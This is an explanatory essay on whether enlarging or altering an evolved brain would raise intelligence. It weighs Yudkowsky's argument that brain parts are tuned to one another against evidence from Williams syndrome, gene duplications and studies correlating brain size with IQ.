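# Can enlarging or modifying an evolved brain make it more intelligent?

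## The argument that brain parts are tuned to one another

Intelligence enhancement means raising a person's or animal's ability to learn, remember and reason above its normal level. Researchers have tried drugs, electrical stimulation, selective breeding and changes to genes, and some writers have proposed growing a larger brain. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) define an enhancement as any intervention that improves some subsystem of the body, such as long-term memory, beyond its normal healthy state, or that adds a new capacity. An enhancement in this sense may not be worth having, since a drug that improves memory could still leave its user worse off through side effects.

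Human evolution makes enlarging the brain seem like the natural first step toward greater intelligence. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and much of the difference lies in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the mammalian brain, which is central to perception, planning and reasoning. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon has argued that the frontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, mattered most because it grew relative to the rest. If a larger frontal cortex helped turn apes into humans, enlarging it further might seem likely to raise intelligence above the human level.

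According to the tuning argument, the parts of a brain have adapted to one another's current form, so changing one part is likely to impair the whole. This is a reason to doubt that enlarging or modifying an evolved brain would make it more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, set out the argument in a January 2009 essay.

### Modules, and three kinds of change

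The argument presupposes that a brain has parts, which psychologists often call modules. In *A Hierarchical Model of the Evolution of Human Brain Specializations*, the anthropologist H. Clark Barrett (2013) lists the properties usually associated with the word. A module is supposed to develop in much the same way in everyone, whatever their surroundings, to handle one type of information, and to work automatically, whatever other systems are doing. Barrett sees no reason why these properties should go together. Evolution can produce a specialised part that learns, constantly exchanges signals with its neighbours, and responds to things no ancestor encountered.

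The tuning argument requires only a minimal definition of a module, as a part of a brain or network that does a particular job and is more densely connected internally than to the rest. The argument does not depend on whether modules are innate. It would be weaker if modules were sealed off from one another, since a part that worked independently of its neighbours could hardly depend on their size.

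An intervention can enlarge one part of the brain and leave the others alone. It can also enlarge the whole brain in proportion, with each part growing by the ratio that normally goes with a larger brain. These ratios differ between parts. In mammals, for example, the cortex takes up a growing share as brains get bigger. A third kind of intervention leaves all the sizes as they are and changes a function, such as the level of a signalling chemical or the speed at which cells fire. Yudkowsky's essay is mostly about enlarging one part and shifting chemical levels, though some of its wording would cover any change.

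### The argument step by step

A species' environment of evolutionary adaptedness is the surroundings in which it evolved. Bostrom and Sandberg explain that the term covers every pressure on its ancestors over recent evolutionary time, including climate, predators, parasites and other members of the species. For humans, that period is at least 200,000 years. Yudkowsky applies the idea to the parts of the brain, each of which has adapted to an environment made up mostly of the other parts as they are now. Natural selection kept a given version of the frontal cortex because it worked well in a certain chemical environment, next to a parietal cortex that was a certain size and sent it signals of a certain strength.

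Yudkowsky argues that selection makes a brain part robust only over the tested range, meaning the sizes, strengths and chemical levels over which natural selection has acted on that part. Selection has tried out hominid brains billions of times over thousands of generations, but that doesn't make the human brain robust to changes outside this range. Brains regularly lose single neurons, and they cope. But no ancestor had a frontal cortex twice the present size in an otherwise ordinary brain, so selection never weeded out the brains that would have coped badly with one. Yudkowsky grants that such a brain might still work, because evolution sometimes hits on a simple solution that also covers new conditions, but he expects that quite often the new condition falls outside what the solution covers.

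The range therefore has to cover combinations of values as well as single ones. A large frontal cortex and a small parietal cortex may each lie within ordinary human variation, but the combination lies well outside anything that selection has acted on. Yudkowsky's leading example, the genetic condition Williams syndrome, involves altered proportions of this kind.

Yudkowsky cites psychosis as evidence that the range is narrow. The leading hypotheses at the time blamed too much dopamine in one place or too little glutamate in another. The proposed imbalances were so slight that years of brain imaging had not pinned them down, yet they could leave a person convinced that everyone in the room belongs to a conspiracy. This is decent evidence that the brain tolerates little variation in some chemical settings, but much weaker evidence about size. A brain could be sensitive to small changes in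 dopamine and still tolerate having a tenth more cortex.

A reader of the essay objected that evolution also favours modular construction, which is why kidney transplants work even though no ancestor ever received one. The objection has some force against the idea that an evolved body resists all tampering. But a donor kidney is an ordinary kidney doing an ordinary amount of work, so a transplant shows only that one part can replace another of the same kind. Enlarging the frontal cortex is more like tripling the size of a kidney, and transplants don't show whether the body would benefit from that.

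The last step of the argument concerns repeated changes. Even if one modification works, the next must work in a brain already outside the tested range and be compatible with the first. Yudkowsky suggests that by the fifth or sixth modification, the earlier ones may have used up whatever tolerance the brain had. Possible conflicts also multiply, since two changes form one pair but six form fifteen, and any pair may clash. Natural selection does not prepare brains for future changes, so there is no reason to expect that it left room for upgrades.

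On this argument, a larger frontal cortex need not mean a better mind, and a series of such improvements will probably end in damage. Yudkowsky allowed that someone who understood the brain well enough could upgrade one part while adjusting the five that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those, and that a cleanly designed artificial mind might upgrade itself with far less trouble. Yudkowsky also supports enhancing human intelligence. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe it as the most promising of several paths for a world that has stopped developing advanced AI, and they expect the enhanced people to have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of such enhancement, cites Yudkowsky's support as one of its reasons. This support is consistent with the 2009 argument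 as long as the changes stay modest, because the danger it describes grows with distance from the tested range.

A gap that is harder to close is that the argument treats the fit between brain parts as settled in advance by evolution, although part of that fit develops anew in each individual. Barrett describes how brain tissue becomes tuned during development to inputs from the senses and from other brain regions. The same genes can therefore build different brains in different conditions, and biologists call the mapping from conditions to outcomes a reaction norm. An undifferentiated patch of tissue that receives two unlike kinds of input may even split into two modules, one for each kind. The fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, becomes more selective for them as a child grows up. In training studies, it also responded to unfamiliar objects once people had seen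 enough of them.

If development does this much of the fitting, a part that is larger from the start of life may end up fitted to its neighbours at the new size. But developmental processes have themselves been tested only over a limited range, and it would take experiments to find out how far beyond that range they still work.

### Algernon's Law

Readers often confuse the tuning argument with an older claim by the same writer. In *Algernon's Law*, a guide to surgical intelligence enhancement revised in 1999, Yudkowsky (1996) wrote, "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*.

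Human brains expanded enormously in the recent past, but progress since then seems to have been very slow. According to this argument, if a simple mutation could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, it should have appeared and spread by now. It has not, so any simple mutation with that effect must have side effects that made the people who carried it leave fewer descendants.

Algernon's Law doesn't depend on brain parts being tuned to one another. Yudkowsky assumed something close to the opposite, that because the main mechanisms of human thought are recent, few of them should be so interdependent as to make further evolution difficult. The two claims also predict different kinds of harm. The tuning argument predicts harm to thinking itself, while under Algernon's Law the harm could be anything that would have reduced reproduction in the ancestral environment, such as a larger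 appetite.

An early form of the tuning argument appears in the older text, in a passage on what Yudkowsky called Specialization. This meant keeping one module under constant stimulation, preferably from childhood, so that it captured neurons that would otherwise have served other modules. The other modules would then have fewer neurons. Each module's inner workings may also be suited to a particular level of resources, in which case the specialist would lose more than he or she gained. Yudkowsky still thought some such trades worth making, since a person with blind spots and one unprecedented ability could solve problems that nobody else can.

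He also wrote that the law can be overcome, though not by accident. Engineers can design packages of changes that compensate for one another. Each change would be harmful alone, and evolution would need eons to assemble such a package.

Hal Finney (2002), a programmer and cryptographer, was not convinced, for two reasons. First, evolution has had little time. Finney put the human line at about a million years, or some 50,000 generations. Bacteria that divide every hour go through that many in about six years. Humans also share 98% of their genome with chimpanzees, which suggested to Finney that many simple differences remain untried. Second, a change that was once a disadvantage can be harmless now. Larger heads used to kill mothers and babies, but surgeons can now perform Caesarean sections. A childhood longer by a few years would have been dangerous on the savannah but would be tolerable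 today.

Finney's point about time holds better for mutations with a slight advantage than for those with a large one. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, a beneficial mutation takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it if its fitness advantage is 0.1%, but only 92 if the advantage is 10%. Finney's 50,000 generations are therefore ample for a mutation with a large advantage, once it has occurred. They are not many for a mutation with a slight one, and a gene that made people much cleverer may have had only a slight effect on how many children they raised. A stretch of DNA can also stay the same in two species either because no mutation occurred there or because every mutation there was harmful and disappeared, so the shared 98% is weaker evidence than Finney wanted.

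The shortage of time also weakens the tuning argument, although Finney was not discussing that argument. A brain that reached its present proportions only recently has had little time to become finely tuned to them.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom and Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned this kind of reasoning into a test for particular proposals. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if a change would be an improvement, we have not already evolved it. They allow three kinds of good answer.

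The first is changed tradeoffs, where a trait is a compromise suited to conditions that no longer hold. Brain growth is their example. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, or 60% in newborns. Food was often scarce, and the width of the birth canal limited the size of a baby's head. Today most people in rich countries have more food than they need, and obstetricians can deliver a baby whose head is too large for the birth canal. A treatment that moderately increased brain growth in the womb, or prolonged it a little in infancy, would pass because we can see why it used to be a bad idea and why it may no longer be one.

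Value discordance covers cases in which people want something other than what selection rewards, such as contraception. Because selection rewards reproduction, it is unsurprising that humans never evolved a convenient way to turn off fertility, and the lack of one is not a sign that contraceptives must have a hidden flaw.

Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what selection can reach. Selection cannot produce some materials, some improvements need more time than they have had, and sometimes every small step towards a better design makes things worse. The human appendix may be an example of this last problem. It easily becomes infected, and before surgery the infection often killed, so people without an appendix would probably have done better. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more often than a larger one, so selection, which works by small steps, may have kept the organ at its present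 size. A surgeon can remove it in one operation. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), an update that renames this category "evolutionary incapacity", stresses that genetic engineers have the same advantage, since they can start from a goal, work out all the changes it requires and make them together.

If the evolutionary history of a trait is unknown, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution, though good evidence from trials or from animals can outweigh it. If the history is known and none of the three answers fits, they expect the intervention to fail or backfire. Finding a good answer removes one warning sign but doesn't guarantee that the intervention will work.

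A larger brain can meet the challenge of explaining why selection did not favour it, because it needs more food and makes birth harder, but it could still think badly if its parts no longer matched. The tuning argument concerns this second problem, the effect of a change on how the brain works. The challenge and the tuning argument are closely related, however, for changes to several parts at once. If brain parts really are tuned to one another, many improvements will need simultaneous changes, which selection is bad at producing but a planner might find.

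### Enlarging everything at once

In a comment on the 2009 essay, the economist Robin Hanson replied that one could try to avoid mismatch by keeping the brain's parts in proportion. He thought it obvious that speeding up every part by the same factor should work, and a good bet that adding neurons to every part by the same factor would work too. One could then search for better relative sizes. Hanson argued that evolution was short of both fast components and large numbers of them, so there is no obvious evolutionary reason to expect such changes to fail.

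Another reader replied about speed, noting that the brain has no single clock that one could turn up. It keeps time through its neurons and their firing, and it learns partly by linking events that happen close together. Suppose a circuit links two events whenever they occur within one second of each other. At double speed, that window shrinks to half a second, but a dropped cup still takes just as long to hit the floor, so the circuit may no longer link the fall with the crash. The parts of the brain would still match one another, but they would no longer match the body and the outside world, which would still run at the old speed. The reader thought people might adapt, though not easily.

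Enlarging a brain raises a similar difficulty, even if all its parts grow in proportion. Many fibres have to run further, so signals arrive later unless the fibres also conduct faster. And if the brain has more neurons but each keeps the same number of connections, each neuron connects to a smaller fraction of the others.

Still, the reply relies on brain parts being tuned to one another, since parts tuned to certain ratios should keep working if those ratios stay the same. To reject the reply, a defender of the tuning argument has to argue that absolute size matters too, or that nobody knows the right ratios for a brain larger than any human's.

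The brains of human ancestors grew over a long period and kept working, which might appear to settle the question in Hanson's favor. Yudkowsky reads the record differently. According to *New report*, which announces his later study of intelligence growth, the increase shows that extra brain was bringing rising returns in fitness, presumably because the algorithms that wire the brain were improving. It does not directly show how much intelligence a given amount of extra brain adds. On this reading, brains grew larger as their wiring improved, so an engineer who copied only the growth in size would gain less than evolution did.

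### A toy example

A small formula makes the disagreement easier to see. It is an illustration only; nobody has fitted it to a brain. Take a brain with two parts of size *x* and *y*, both starting at 1, and let its performance be

P = ln *x* + ln *y* − *k* (ln(*x*/*y*))²

The two logarithms mean that more of either part helps, but with diminishing returns, since each doubling adds the same amount. The last term is a penalty for mismatch, which is zero when the parts are equal and grows with the square of the gap between them. The constant *k* measures how tightly the parts are tuned to each other. For simplicity, the formula keeps the right ratio at one for every brain size and leaves out the demands of food and birth.

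At the start P is 0. Enlarging both parts by 20% adds 2 × ln 1.2, or 0.365, whatever the value of *k*. This is Hanson's case. Enlarging *x* alone by 20% adds 0.182 − 0.033*k*. With loose tuning that is still a gain, and it turns into a loss once *k* exceeds about 5.5. The outcome for other values looks like this:

| *k* | *x* alone, 20% larger | *x* alone, 50% larger | Enlargement of *x* at which the gain is gone |
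|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.149 | +0.241 | 172% |
| 2 | +0.116 | +0.077 | 65% |
| 5 | +0.016 | −0.417 | 22% |
| 10 | −0.150 | −1.239 | 11% |

The penalty grows with the square of the mismatch, so it is almost flat near the point where the parts match, and a small enough enlargement of one part helps at any value of *k*. When *k* is 10, an 11% enlargement is enough to cancel the gain, but when *k* is 1, one could more than double the part and still have a net gain. A single successful experiment with a modest enlargement therefore does not refute the tuning argument, nor does a single disaster after a drastic enlargement establish it.

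The formula also reproduces Yudkowsky's point about repeated changes. When *k* is 2 and *x* is enlarged by 20% three times in a row, the first step adds 0.116, the second subtracts 0.017 and the third subtracts 0.150. The formula also shows why packages of changes can succeed where single ones fail. When *k* is 10, enlarging either part alone by 20% does harm, while enlarging both adds the full 0.365.

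Both sides could accept a formula of this form, but they disagree about how large *k* is for real brains and how far a given change moves a brain from the proportions at which its parts match. We can't get either number from general reasoning about evolution. We can at least narrow them down by looking at measured cases in which people, mutations or natural selection have enlarged or altered brains or artificial networks. Five questions help us work out what we can learn from each case.

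1. What was changed: one part, the whole, or a function? In the formula this is the difference between enlarging *x* alone and enlarging both.
2. How far did the change go beyond what evolution had tested? A result from inside the tested range says little about what lies outside it.
3. Did development or learning run after the change? If so, the other parts had a chance to adjust, and the penalty may be much smaller than for the same change in a finished adult brain.
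4. What improved? A higher score on one maze or one memory test is weaker evidence of greater intelligence than a gain across many unlike tasks.
5. What got worse? P is a single number and can hide a loss behind a gain, so an experiment that measured only the ability it set out to raise leaves this question open.

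## Williams syndrome, the argument's first example

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition that affects the heart, face and brain. *Modeling Williams syndrome from a neurodevelopmental perspective* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts its frequency at about one in 7,500 births. People with the syndrome lack one of their two copies of a short stretch of chromosome 7 (7q11.23), which contains 26 to 28 genes. The loss nearly always happens by chance in a single sperm or egg, and the child carries it in every cell. The average IQ is between 50 and 60, with individual scores ranging from 40 to 100. Most people with the syndrome find it very hard to copy a drawing or build a pattern out of blocks, but they speak fluently and are intensely interested in other people, including strangers.

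In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky takes his interpretation of the syndrome from Deacon. On this account, the frontal cortex is too large for the rest of the brain, which makes the mind lopsided.

### How a larger region could win influence

Deacon's *The Symbolic Species* (1997) relies on the displacement hypothesis, an idea about how brains develop. Growing neurons send out more fibres than the adult brain keeps, and these fibres compete for places on the cells they reach. A region with more neurons sends out more fibres and so keeps more places, while smaller regions lose some of theirs. The relative sizes of regions early in life therefore help determine which signals dominate later.

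Deacon's view of human evolution rests on this idea. Deacon argues that the enlarged prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobe, gained connections, which strongly biased the brain towards the kind of associative learning that language needs. In an article in the journal *Zygon*, Deacon added that this change also reduced certain sensory and motor abilities.

Deacon described the whole posterior cortex as shrunken in Williams syndrome, but not the frontal lobes or cerebellum. The cerebellum is a densely folded structure at the back of the skull that helps coordinate movement. The frontal lobes are not enlarged, but if relative size is what counts, ordinary frontal lobes in a shrunken brain should function like enlarged ones.

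Yudkowsky used this to explain why people with the syndrome seemed to have enhanced verbal abilities even though no part of their brain had grown. Perhaps frontal signals that direct attention to speech and faces override weaker signals from elsewhere, so the child constantly practises talking and rarely practises anything else. A reader of the essay suggested that practice could enhance verbal abilities without any imbalance between regions, because a child who is bad at most things will practise the one thing that goes well. The reader conceded that practice would not explain why these children don't fear strangers.

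### What the scans found

The back of the brain is smaller in Williams syndrome, as Deacon thought. Total brain volume is 10–15% below normal, according to Chen and colleagues, and parts of the parietal and occipital lobes remain small after adjusting for this. The most consistent finding is in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe that people use to judge shapes and positions. *Dorsal visual stream and LIMK1* (2023) reports less grey matter there in 31 children with the syndrome than in 64 other children. Twelve of the children with the syndrome also played a game like Tetris in a scanner, and the same area was less active in them than in controls.

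The evidence that the frontal lobes are spared is weaker. Much of the early support came from comparisons with Down syndrome. In *Williams Syndrome and the Brain*, Lenhoff, Wang and colleagues (1997) reported that the cortex was smaller than normal in both conditions but that the frontal lobes were better preserved in Williams syndrome. This finding is compatible with some frontal loss in Williams syndrome.

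Meda, Pryweller and Thornton-Wells (2012), in *Regional Brain Differences in Cortical Thickness, Surface Area and Subcortical Volume*, compared 31 people with the syndrome with 50 controls and adjusted for the space inside the skull. In people with the syndrome, the cortex had significantly less surface area in 26 regions, 11 of them in the frontal lobes. The largest differences were in the upper parietal lobe, but both parts of Broca's area, a left frontal region important for producing speech, also had less surface area. This is unexpected if language is strong in this syndrome because the frontal cortex is relatively large. But the cortex was thicker than normal in some places, so a study that measured only volume could miss a loss of area. The participants with the syndrome came from a music camp and may not have been typical.

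Studies also disagree about particular regions. Meda and colleagues list earlier reports of both larger and smaller volumes in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. Hoeft, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping Genetically Controlled Neural Circuits of Social Behavior and Visuo-Motor Integration*, found the right orbitofrontal cortex enlarged relative to brain size. In the same study, the left amygdala, a structure involved in fear, was on average larger than in controls in one sample and smaller in another. It averaged 1.80 ml in 42 people with the syndrome and 1.60 ml in 40 controls in the first sample, and 1.85 ml in 30 people with the syndrome and 2.10 ml in 14 controls in the second, which was scanned on a different machine. Chen and colleagues describe the cerebellum as smaller than normal in absolute terms but larger relative to the skull.

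The fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the back of the brain, is clearly an exception to the shrinkage of the posterior cortex. Hoeft and colleagues found it enlarged. It contains the face area that Barrett used as an example of a module tuned by experience. According to *Contrasting neurofunctional correlates of face- and visuospatial-processing in children and adolescents*, the gyrus was overactive in children and adolescents with the syndrome during two face tasks but not during two spatial tasks, while the intraparietal sulcus was underactive only during the spatial tasks. The unusual interest in faces may therefore depend at least partly on a posterior region.

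The displacement hypothesis is about connections, and volumes are only indirect evidence for those. Gagliardi, Arrigoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Different Brain*, measured connections in ten young adults with the syndrome, although movement in the scanner left nine usable scans for each type of measurement. Their first method inferred the paths of nerve fibres from the way water moves through brain tissue. People with the syndrome had more connections than controls between the parieto-occipital region and the frontal lobes. Deacon's account predicts roughly this, but the method can't tell which way the signals travel, so it doesn't show that the frontal lobes control the parieto-occipital region.

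The second method measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together while people rested. Eight of 16 brain networks differed from those of controls. All eight contained areas where this coordination was weaker, and two also contained small areas where it was stronger. The extra fibres did not come with stronger coordination. Neither measure was related to IQ, but with nine people in each analysis, a modest relationship would have been easy to miss.

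There is also evidence against the idea that frontal signals are too strong. People with Williams syndrome are bad at holding back impulses, keeping information in mind and staying on a task, all of which the frontal lobes help people do. Over 60% of the children also have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, according to *Williams syndrome: on the role of intellectual abilities in anxiety*. Some researchers therefore explain the sociability in the opposite way, as *Preserved search asymmetry in the detection of fearful faces among neutral faces* describes. They think the frontal lobes normally restrain an urge to approach others that most people feel, but fail to do so in Williams syndrome. A post-mortem study, *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (2018), found fewer neurons per volume in one prefrontal area, so a frontal region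 can look spared on a scan even when its tissue is abnormal.

### How good the language is

The belief that language is exceptional in Williams syndrome goes back to striking individual cases. Lenhoff and colleagues describe a teenager with an IQ of 49 whose drawing of an elephant was unrecognisable without labels, but who fluently described an elephant's ears, trunk, tusks and temper. When asked to list animals, people with the syndrome often named a yak or an ibex. They also did better than people with Down syndrome on every test of grammar. But Down syndrome tends to impair language more than other abilities, so people with Down syndrome are a low standard for comparison, even when their IQ is the same.

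Against the general population, the scores are poor. The table gives average IQs from three samples, where 100 is normal.

| Sample with Williams syndrome | Verbal IQ | Performance (non-verbal) IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeft and colleagues, first group (42 people) | 71.9 | 67.6 |
| Hoeft and colleagues, second group (30 people) | 63.1 | 68.3 |
| Gagliardi and colleagues (10 people) | 61.9 | 56.2 |

Verbal IQ includes mental arithmetic, so it understates how well people with Williams syndrome talk. Even so, the verbal advantage is about five points in two samples and reversed in the third. The profile is most uneven in spatial ability. In the first group, the average score on a block-building test was 4.3, compared with 12.3 among controls.

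People with Williams syndrome develop even their relatively spared skills late and abnormally, according to *Decreased Neuron Density and Increased Glia Density in the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, although Yudkowsky wrote that they often speak early. They tend to understand less than their speech suggests. By 1997 there were already signs of trouble with grammar in French and Italian, which have many more word endings than English. The skill most clearly at the ordinary adult level was telling unfamiliar faces apart, which Lenhoff and colleagues reported.

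The uneven profile once persuaded some researchers that a few genes could build one mental faculty without affecting the others. Landau and Ferrara (2013), in *Space and language in Williams syndrome*, trace this inference to the early work. Karmiloff-Smith and Thomas (2003), in *What can developmental disorders tell us about the neurocomputational constraints that shape development?*, opposed this use of the syndrome. An adult's uneven profile comes from a brain that developed differently from infancy, so a good score need not come from a normal module. This criticism hardly weakens Deacon's account, which is itself about development. The test scores are a more serious problem, because Yudkowsky's explanation was meant to account for enhanced verbal abilities, and there is little sign that these abilities exceed other people's.

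### Missing genes and faulty cells

A rival explanation is that the missing genes change cells and circuits directly. The altered sizes would then be one effect among many and need not cause the behaviour. Researchers can check this by studying the rare people who lack only some of the genes usually missing in Williams syndrome.

Hoeft and colleagues studied eight of them. One man had kept the genes *GTF2I* and *GTF2IRD1*. His intraparietal sulcus was within the normal range and his IQ was 88, but he scored 21 when rating his willingness to approach strangers in photographs, compared with averages of 8 for controls and 18 for people with the full deletion. A father and his five children, who also had both genes but lacked a short stretch including *LIMK1*, had normal sulci too, and the father scored 28. A third man, who lacked *GTF2I* and *GTF2IRD1*, had the small sulcus typical of the syndrome.

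So at least two of these adults had the sociability without the shrunken parietal region that frontal signals were supposed to overpower. But the right orbitofrontal cortex was enlarged in all eight people, so a defender of Deacon could argue that a local imbalance remained. Studies also disagree about which genes cause which effects. *Dorsal visual stream and LIMK1* reports a milder form of the parietal deficit in 12 people with short deletions that included *LIMK1*, which conflicts with the finding of normal sulci in the family.

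The effects of these genes are easier to separate in mice, because researchers can delete the matching genes a few at a time. Chen and colleagues review several such strains. Mice that lacked one half of the region had brains nearly 10% smaller than normal. They did not spend extra time near another mouse in a standard preference test, but they showed more social interest in a different test. Mice that lacked the other half, which contains *Gtf2i*, spent extra time with other mice and had brains close to normal size. Mice that lacked just one copy of *Gtf2i* were unusually sociable, with no significant change in brain anatomy. At least in mice, the syndrome's best-known trait can appear without a significant change in the proportions of the brain.

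Other mice lacked *Gtf2i* only in the excitatory neurons of the forebrain, which activate other neurons. They were more sociable and more anxious than normal and had poor fine motor control. Two drugs that enhance myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres, improved their behaviour. In mice with the complete deletion, two weeks of a drug that acts on the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals restored normal social behaviour and improved thinking. Such a short treatment is very unlikely to have changed the relative sizes of brain regions in grown mice.

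Studies of human cells support the same conclusion. Researchers can turn a patient's skin or blood cells into stem cells and grow neurons from them. Neurons grown this way took longer than normal to reset after firing. An imbalance between brain regions can't explain this fault, because the neurons grew in a dish with no frontal lobe to dominate them. But faulty cells may also make some regions small, which could put those regions at a disadvantage in the competition for connections. The cell work therefore shows that Deacon's mechanism isn't needed to explain everything in the syndrome, but it doesn't rule the mechanism out.

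### An extra copy of the same genes

Some people have three copies of the region instead of two. Doctors first described a case in 2005, in a patient whose severely delayed speech contrasted clearly with Williams syndrome. Dentici, Bergonzini and colleagues (2020), in *7q11.23 Microduplication Syndrome*, examined ten children with the extra copy and gave nine of them psychological tests. Seven of the nine had an anxiety disorder, most had trouble both producing and understanding language, and none had a normal cognitive level. But most of these children had come to the hospital because of a delay or a speech problem. Parents often pass on the extra copy, and earlier studies include carriers of average ability.

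At least some of the brain differences also run in opposite directions. Spectrum (2014) reported results, presented at a neuroscience meeting, from 19 children with Williams syndrome, seven with the duplication and 46 controls, all with IQs in the normal range. The following comparison combines these results with the other work.

| | One copy missing | One extra copy |
|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 10–15% smaller | Larger, with an abnormally large head in 30–50% |
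| Cerebellum, in children of normal IQ | Larger than in controls | Smaller than in controls |
| Strangers | Little fear | Shyness and social anxiety |
| Speech | Fluent for the person's IQ | Often delayed |
| Spatial and drawing skills | Severely impaired | Milder problems, with 6 of 9 children below average |
| General ability | Usually mild to moderate disability | From average to moderate disability |

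The contrast is smaller in daily life. In *A Comparison of Adaptive Functioning Between Children With Duplication 7 Syndrome*, Alfieri, Scibelli and colleagues (2022) matched nine children with Williams syndrome to eight with the duplication by age and IQ, and asked parents how the children managed from day to day. On a scale where 100 is average, the two groups scored 57 and 53 for communication and 69 and 71 for socialising. Neither difference was significant. The samples were very small, and one child in the Williams group had a single-gene mutation and no detectable deletion. But the results suggest that a strong wish for company doesn't necessarily come with skill at getting on with people.

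### Tuned regions or sensitive genes

Both too few and too many copies of these genes tend to lower intelligence, and some traits move in opposite directions. Supporters of the tuning argument could explain this pattern by saying that the normal brain is near an optimum, so a change in either direction makes it worse, but the same pattern would appear if each cell simply needed the right amount of certain proteins. *GTF2I* helps to control many other genes, and a cell with one copy or three may work badly whatever the size of the brain region around it. That would still be a kind of mutual adaptation, but between molecules, and it would tell us little about whether the frontal cortex is tuned to the size of the parietal cortex.

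The toy formula from the previous section shows why low scores can't settle this. If *x*, the frontal part, stays at 1 and *y*, the posterior part, shrinks by 15%, performance falls by 0.163 from the lost tissue alone, even when *k* is zero and the parts are not tuned to each other. The penalty for mismatch adds only 0.026*k*, so it would exceed the loss from missing tissue only if *k* were above about 6. But many healthy people with brains 10–15% smaller than average have normal intelligence, so lost volume alone can't explain an IQ of 55. Mismatched regions and faulty cells remain as candidates, and the evidence from mice and cell cultures is much more direct for faulty cells.

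The deletion that causes Williams syndrome is present from conception, so the brain has all of development to adjust to it. The result is still not a normal mind, which counts against the hope that a growing brain will adjust to any change. But the deletion may affect some of the genes that guide this adjustment. Natural selection has also had little opportunity to make brains cope with the deletion, because it is usually a new mutation and people with the syndrome seldom pass it on.

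Williams syndrome is weaker evidence about enlargement than its place in the 2009 essay suggests, because nobody's frontal cortex grew. The duplication does come with a larger brain and no known gain in intelligence, but the extra genes are active throughout the body and may do harm unrelated to brain size. Other conditions of this type have the same problem, including one at 1q21.1 on chromosome 1. *1q21.1 distal copy number variants are associated with cerebral and cognitive alterations* reports 17% less space inside the skull with a deletion and 10% more with a duplication.

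## People with larger brains

Healthy people's brains vary in size, and nearly every part of a large brain is usually larger. People with large brains are therefore the closest human equivalent of Hanson's proposal to enlarge everything at once. Their brains also developed at the larger size from the start. Nearly all of them are within the tested range, so we can learn from their test scores whether a somewhat larger brain helps, but not what would happen with a very large one.

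### The correlation, and why estimates of it differ

Researchers measure brain volume with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and calculate its correlation with scores on intelligence tests. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship, and 1 means either measure predicts the other perfectly. An early MRI study, from 1991, found correlations of 0.51 in 20 men and 0.33 in 20 women. Later, larger studies mostly found weaker correlations. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) pooled 194 samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and full-scale IQ among healthy people. Squaring that correlation shows that about 6% of the variation in their scores is associated with brain volume.

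Two earlier meta-analyses reported correlations of 0.33 and 0.40, higher than the 0.24 found by Pietschnig and colleagues. Part of the gap comes from a statistical correction. Volunteers are often more alike in ability than the general population, which lowers the correlation, so some analysts adjust for it. The same adjustment raises the 0.24 to 0.29. Correlations were also higher with better tests, averaging 0.31 in healthy samples that took the most thorough tests and 0.19 in those that took merely good ones. Published correlations were slightly higher than unpublished ones, at 0.25 and about 0.21, and estimates have fallen over the years, as often happens when small, striking studies appear first. To see how much such choices matter, Pietschnig and colleagues ran the analysis in 432 defensible ways. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters were no higher than 0.26.

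One large study avoids some of these problems. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, used data from 13,608 adults in UK Biobank, a British health research project, and registered their analysis plan in advance. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and test scores after allowing for sex, age, height and genetic ancestry. An extra 100 cm³ of brain went with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two IQ points. Their main test had only 13 questions and lasted two minutes, so its scores were noisy, which lowers the measured correlation. Correcting for the noise raised the correlation to as much as 0.25.

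In *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) used data from the same project but combined four tests into a measure of general intelligence, and found a correlation of 0.276. They did not adjust for height, but that probably explains little of the difference, since dropping height from the analysis by Nave and colleagues raised the correlation only from 0.19 to 0.21.

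*Brain maps of general cognitive function and spatial correlations*, a 2024 analysis of several cohorts, found that general cognitive ability had a correlation of about 0.18 with the total volume of the cortex, 0.15 with its surface area and 0.07 with its thickness. People with higher scores therefore tend to have a cortex with more surface area, while the link with thickness is weaker.

### Separating cause from shared background

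A larger brain may go with higher scores because a more comfortable childhood produces both. *Family Finances Shape Children's Brain Development, Study Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a study in which family finances and neighbourhood opportunities accounted for about 16% of the variability in children's brain function, far more than IQ did.

Comparing siblings removes much of the difference in family background, because siblings usually share parents, a home and a neighbourhood. If brain size itself affects intelligence, the sibling with the larger brain should tend to score higher on intelligence tests. An early study, *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families*, found a correlation of essentially zero in 36 pairs. But a study this small would detect a true correlation of 0.18 only about one time in five.

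*The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019) reports that, within families, intelligence had a correlation of 0.18 with brain volume in a sample of 1,022 people and 0.19 with head circumference in another sample of 2,698. Both figures include a correction for measurement error. They are lower than most estimates for unrelated people, so differences in family background may explain part of the correlation among unrelated people, but not all of it.

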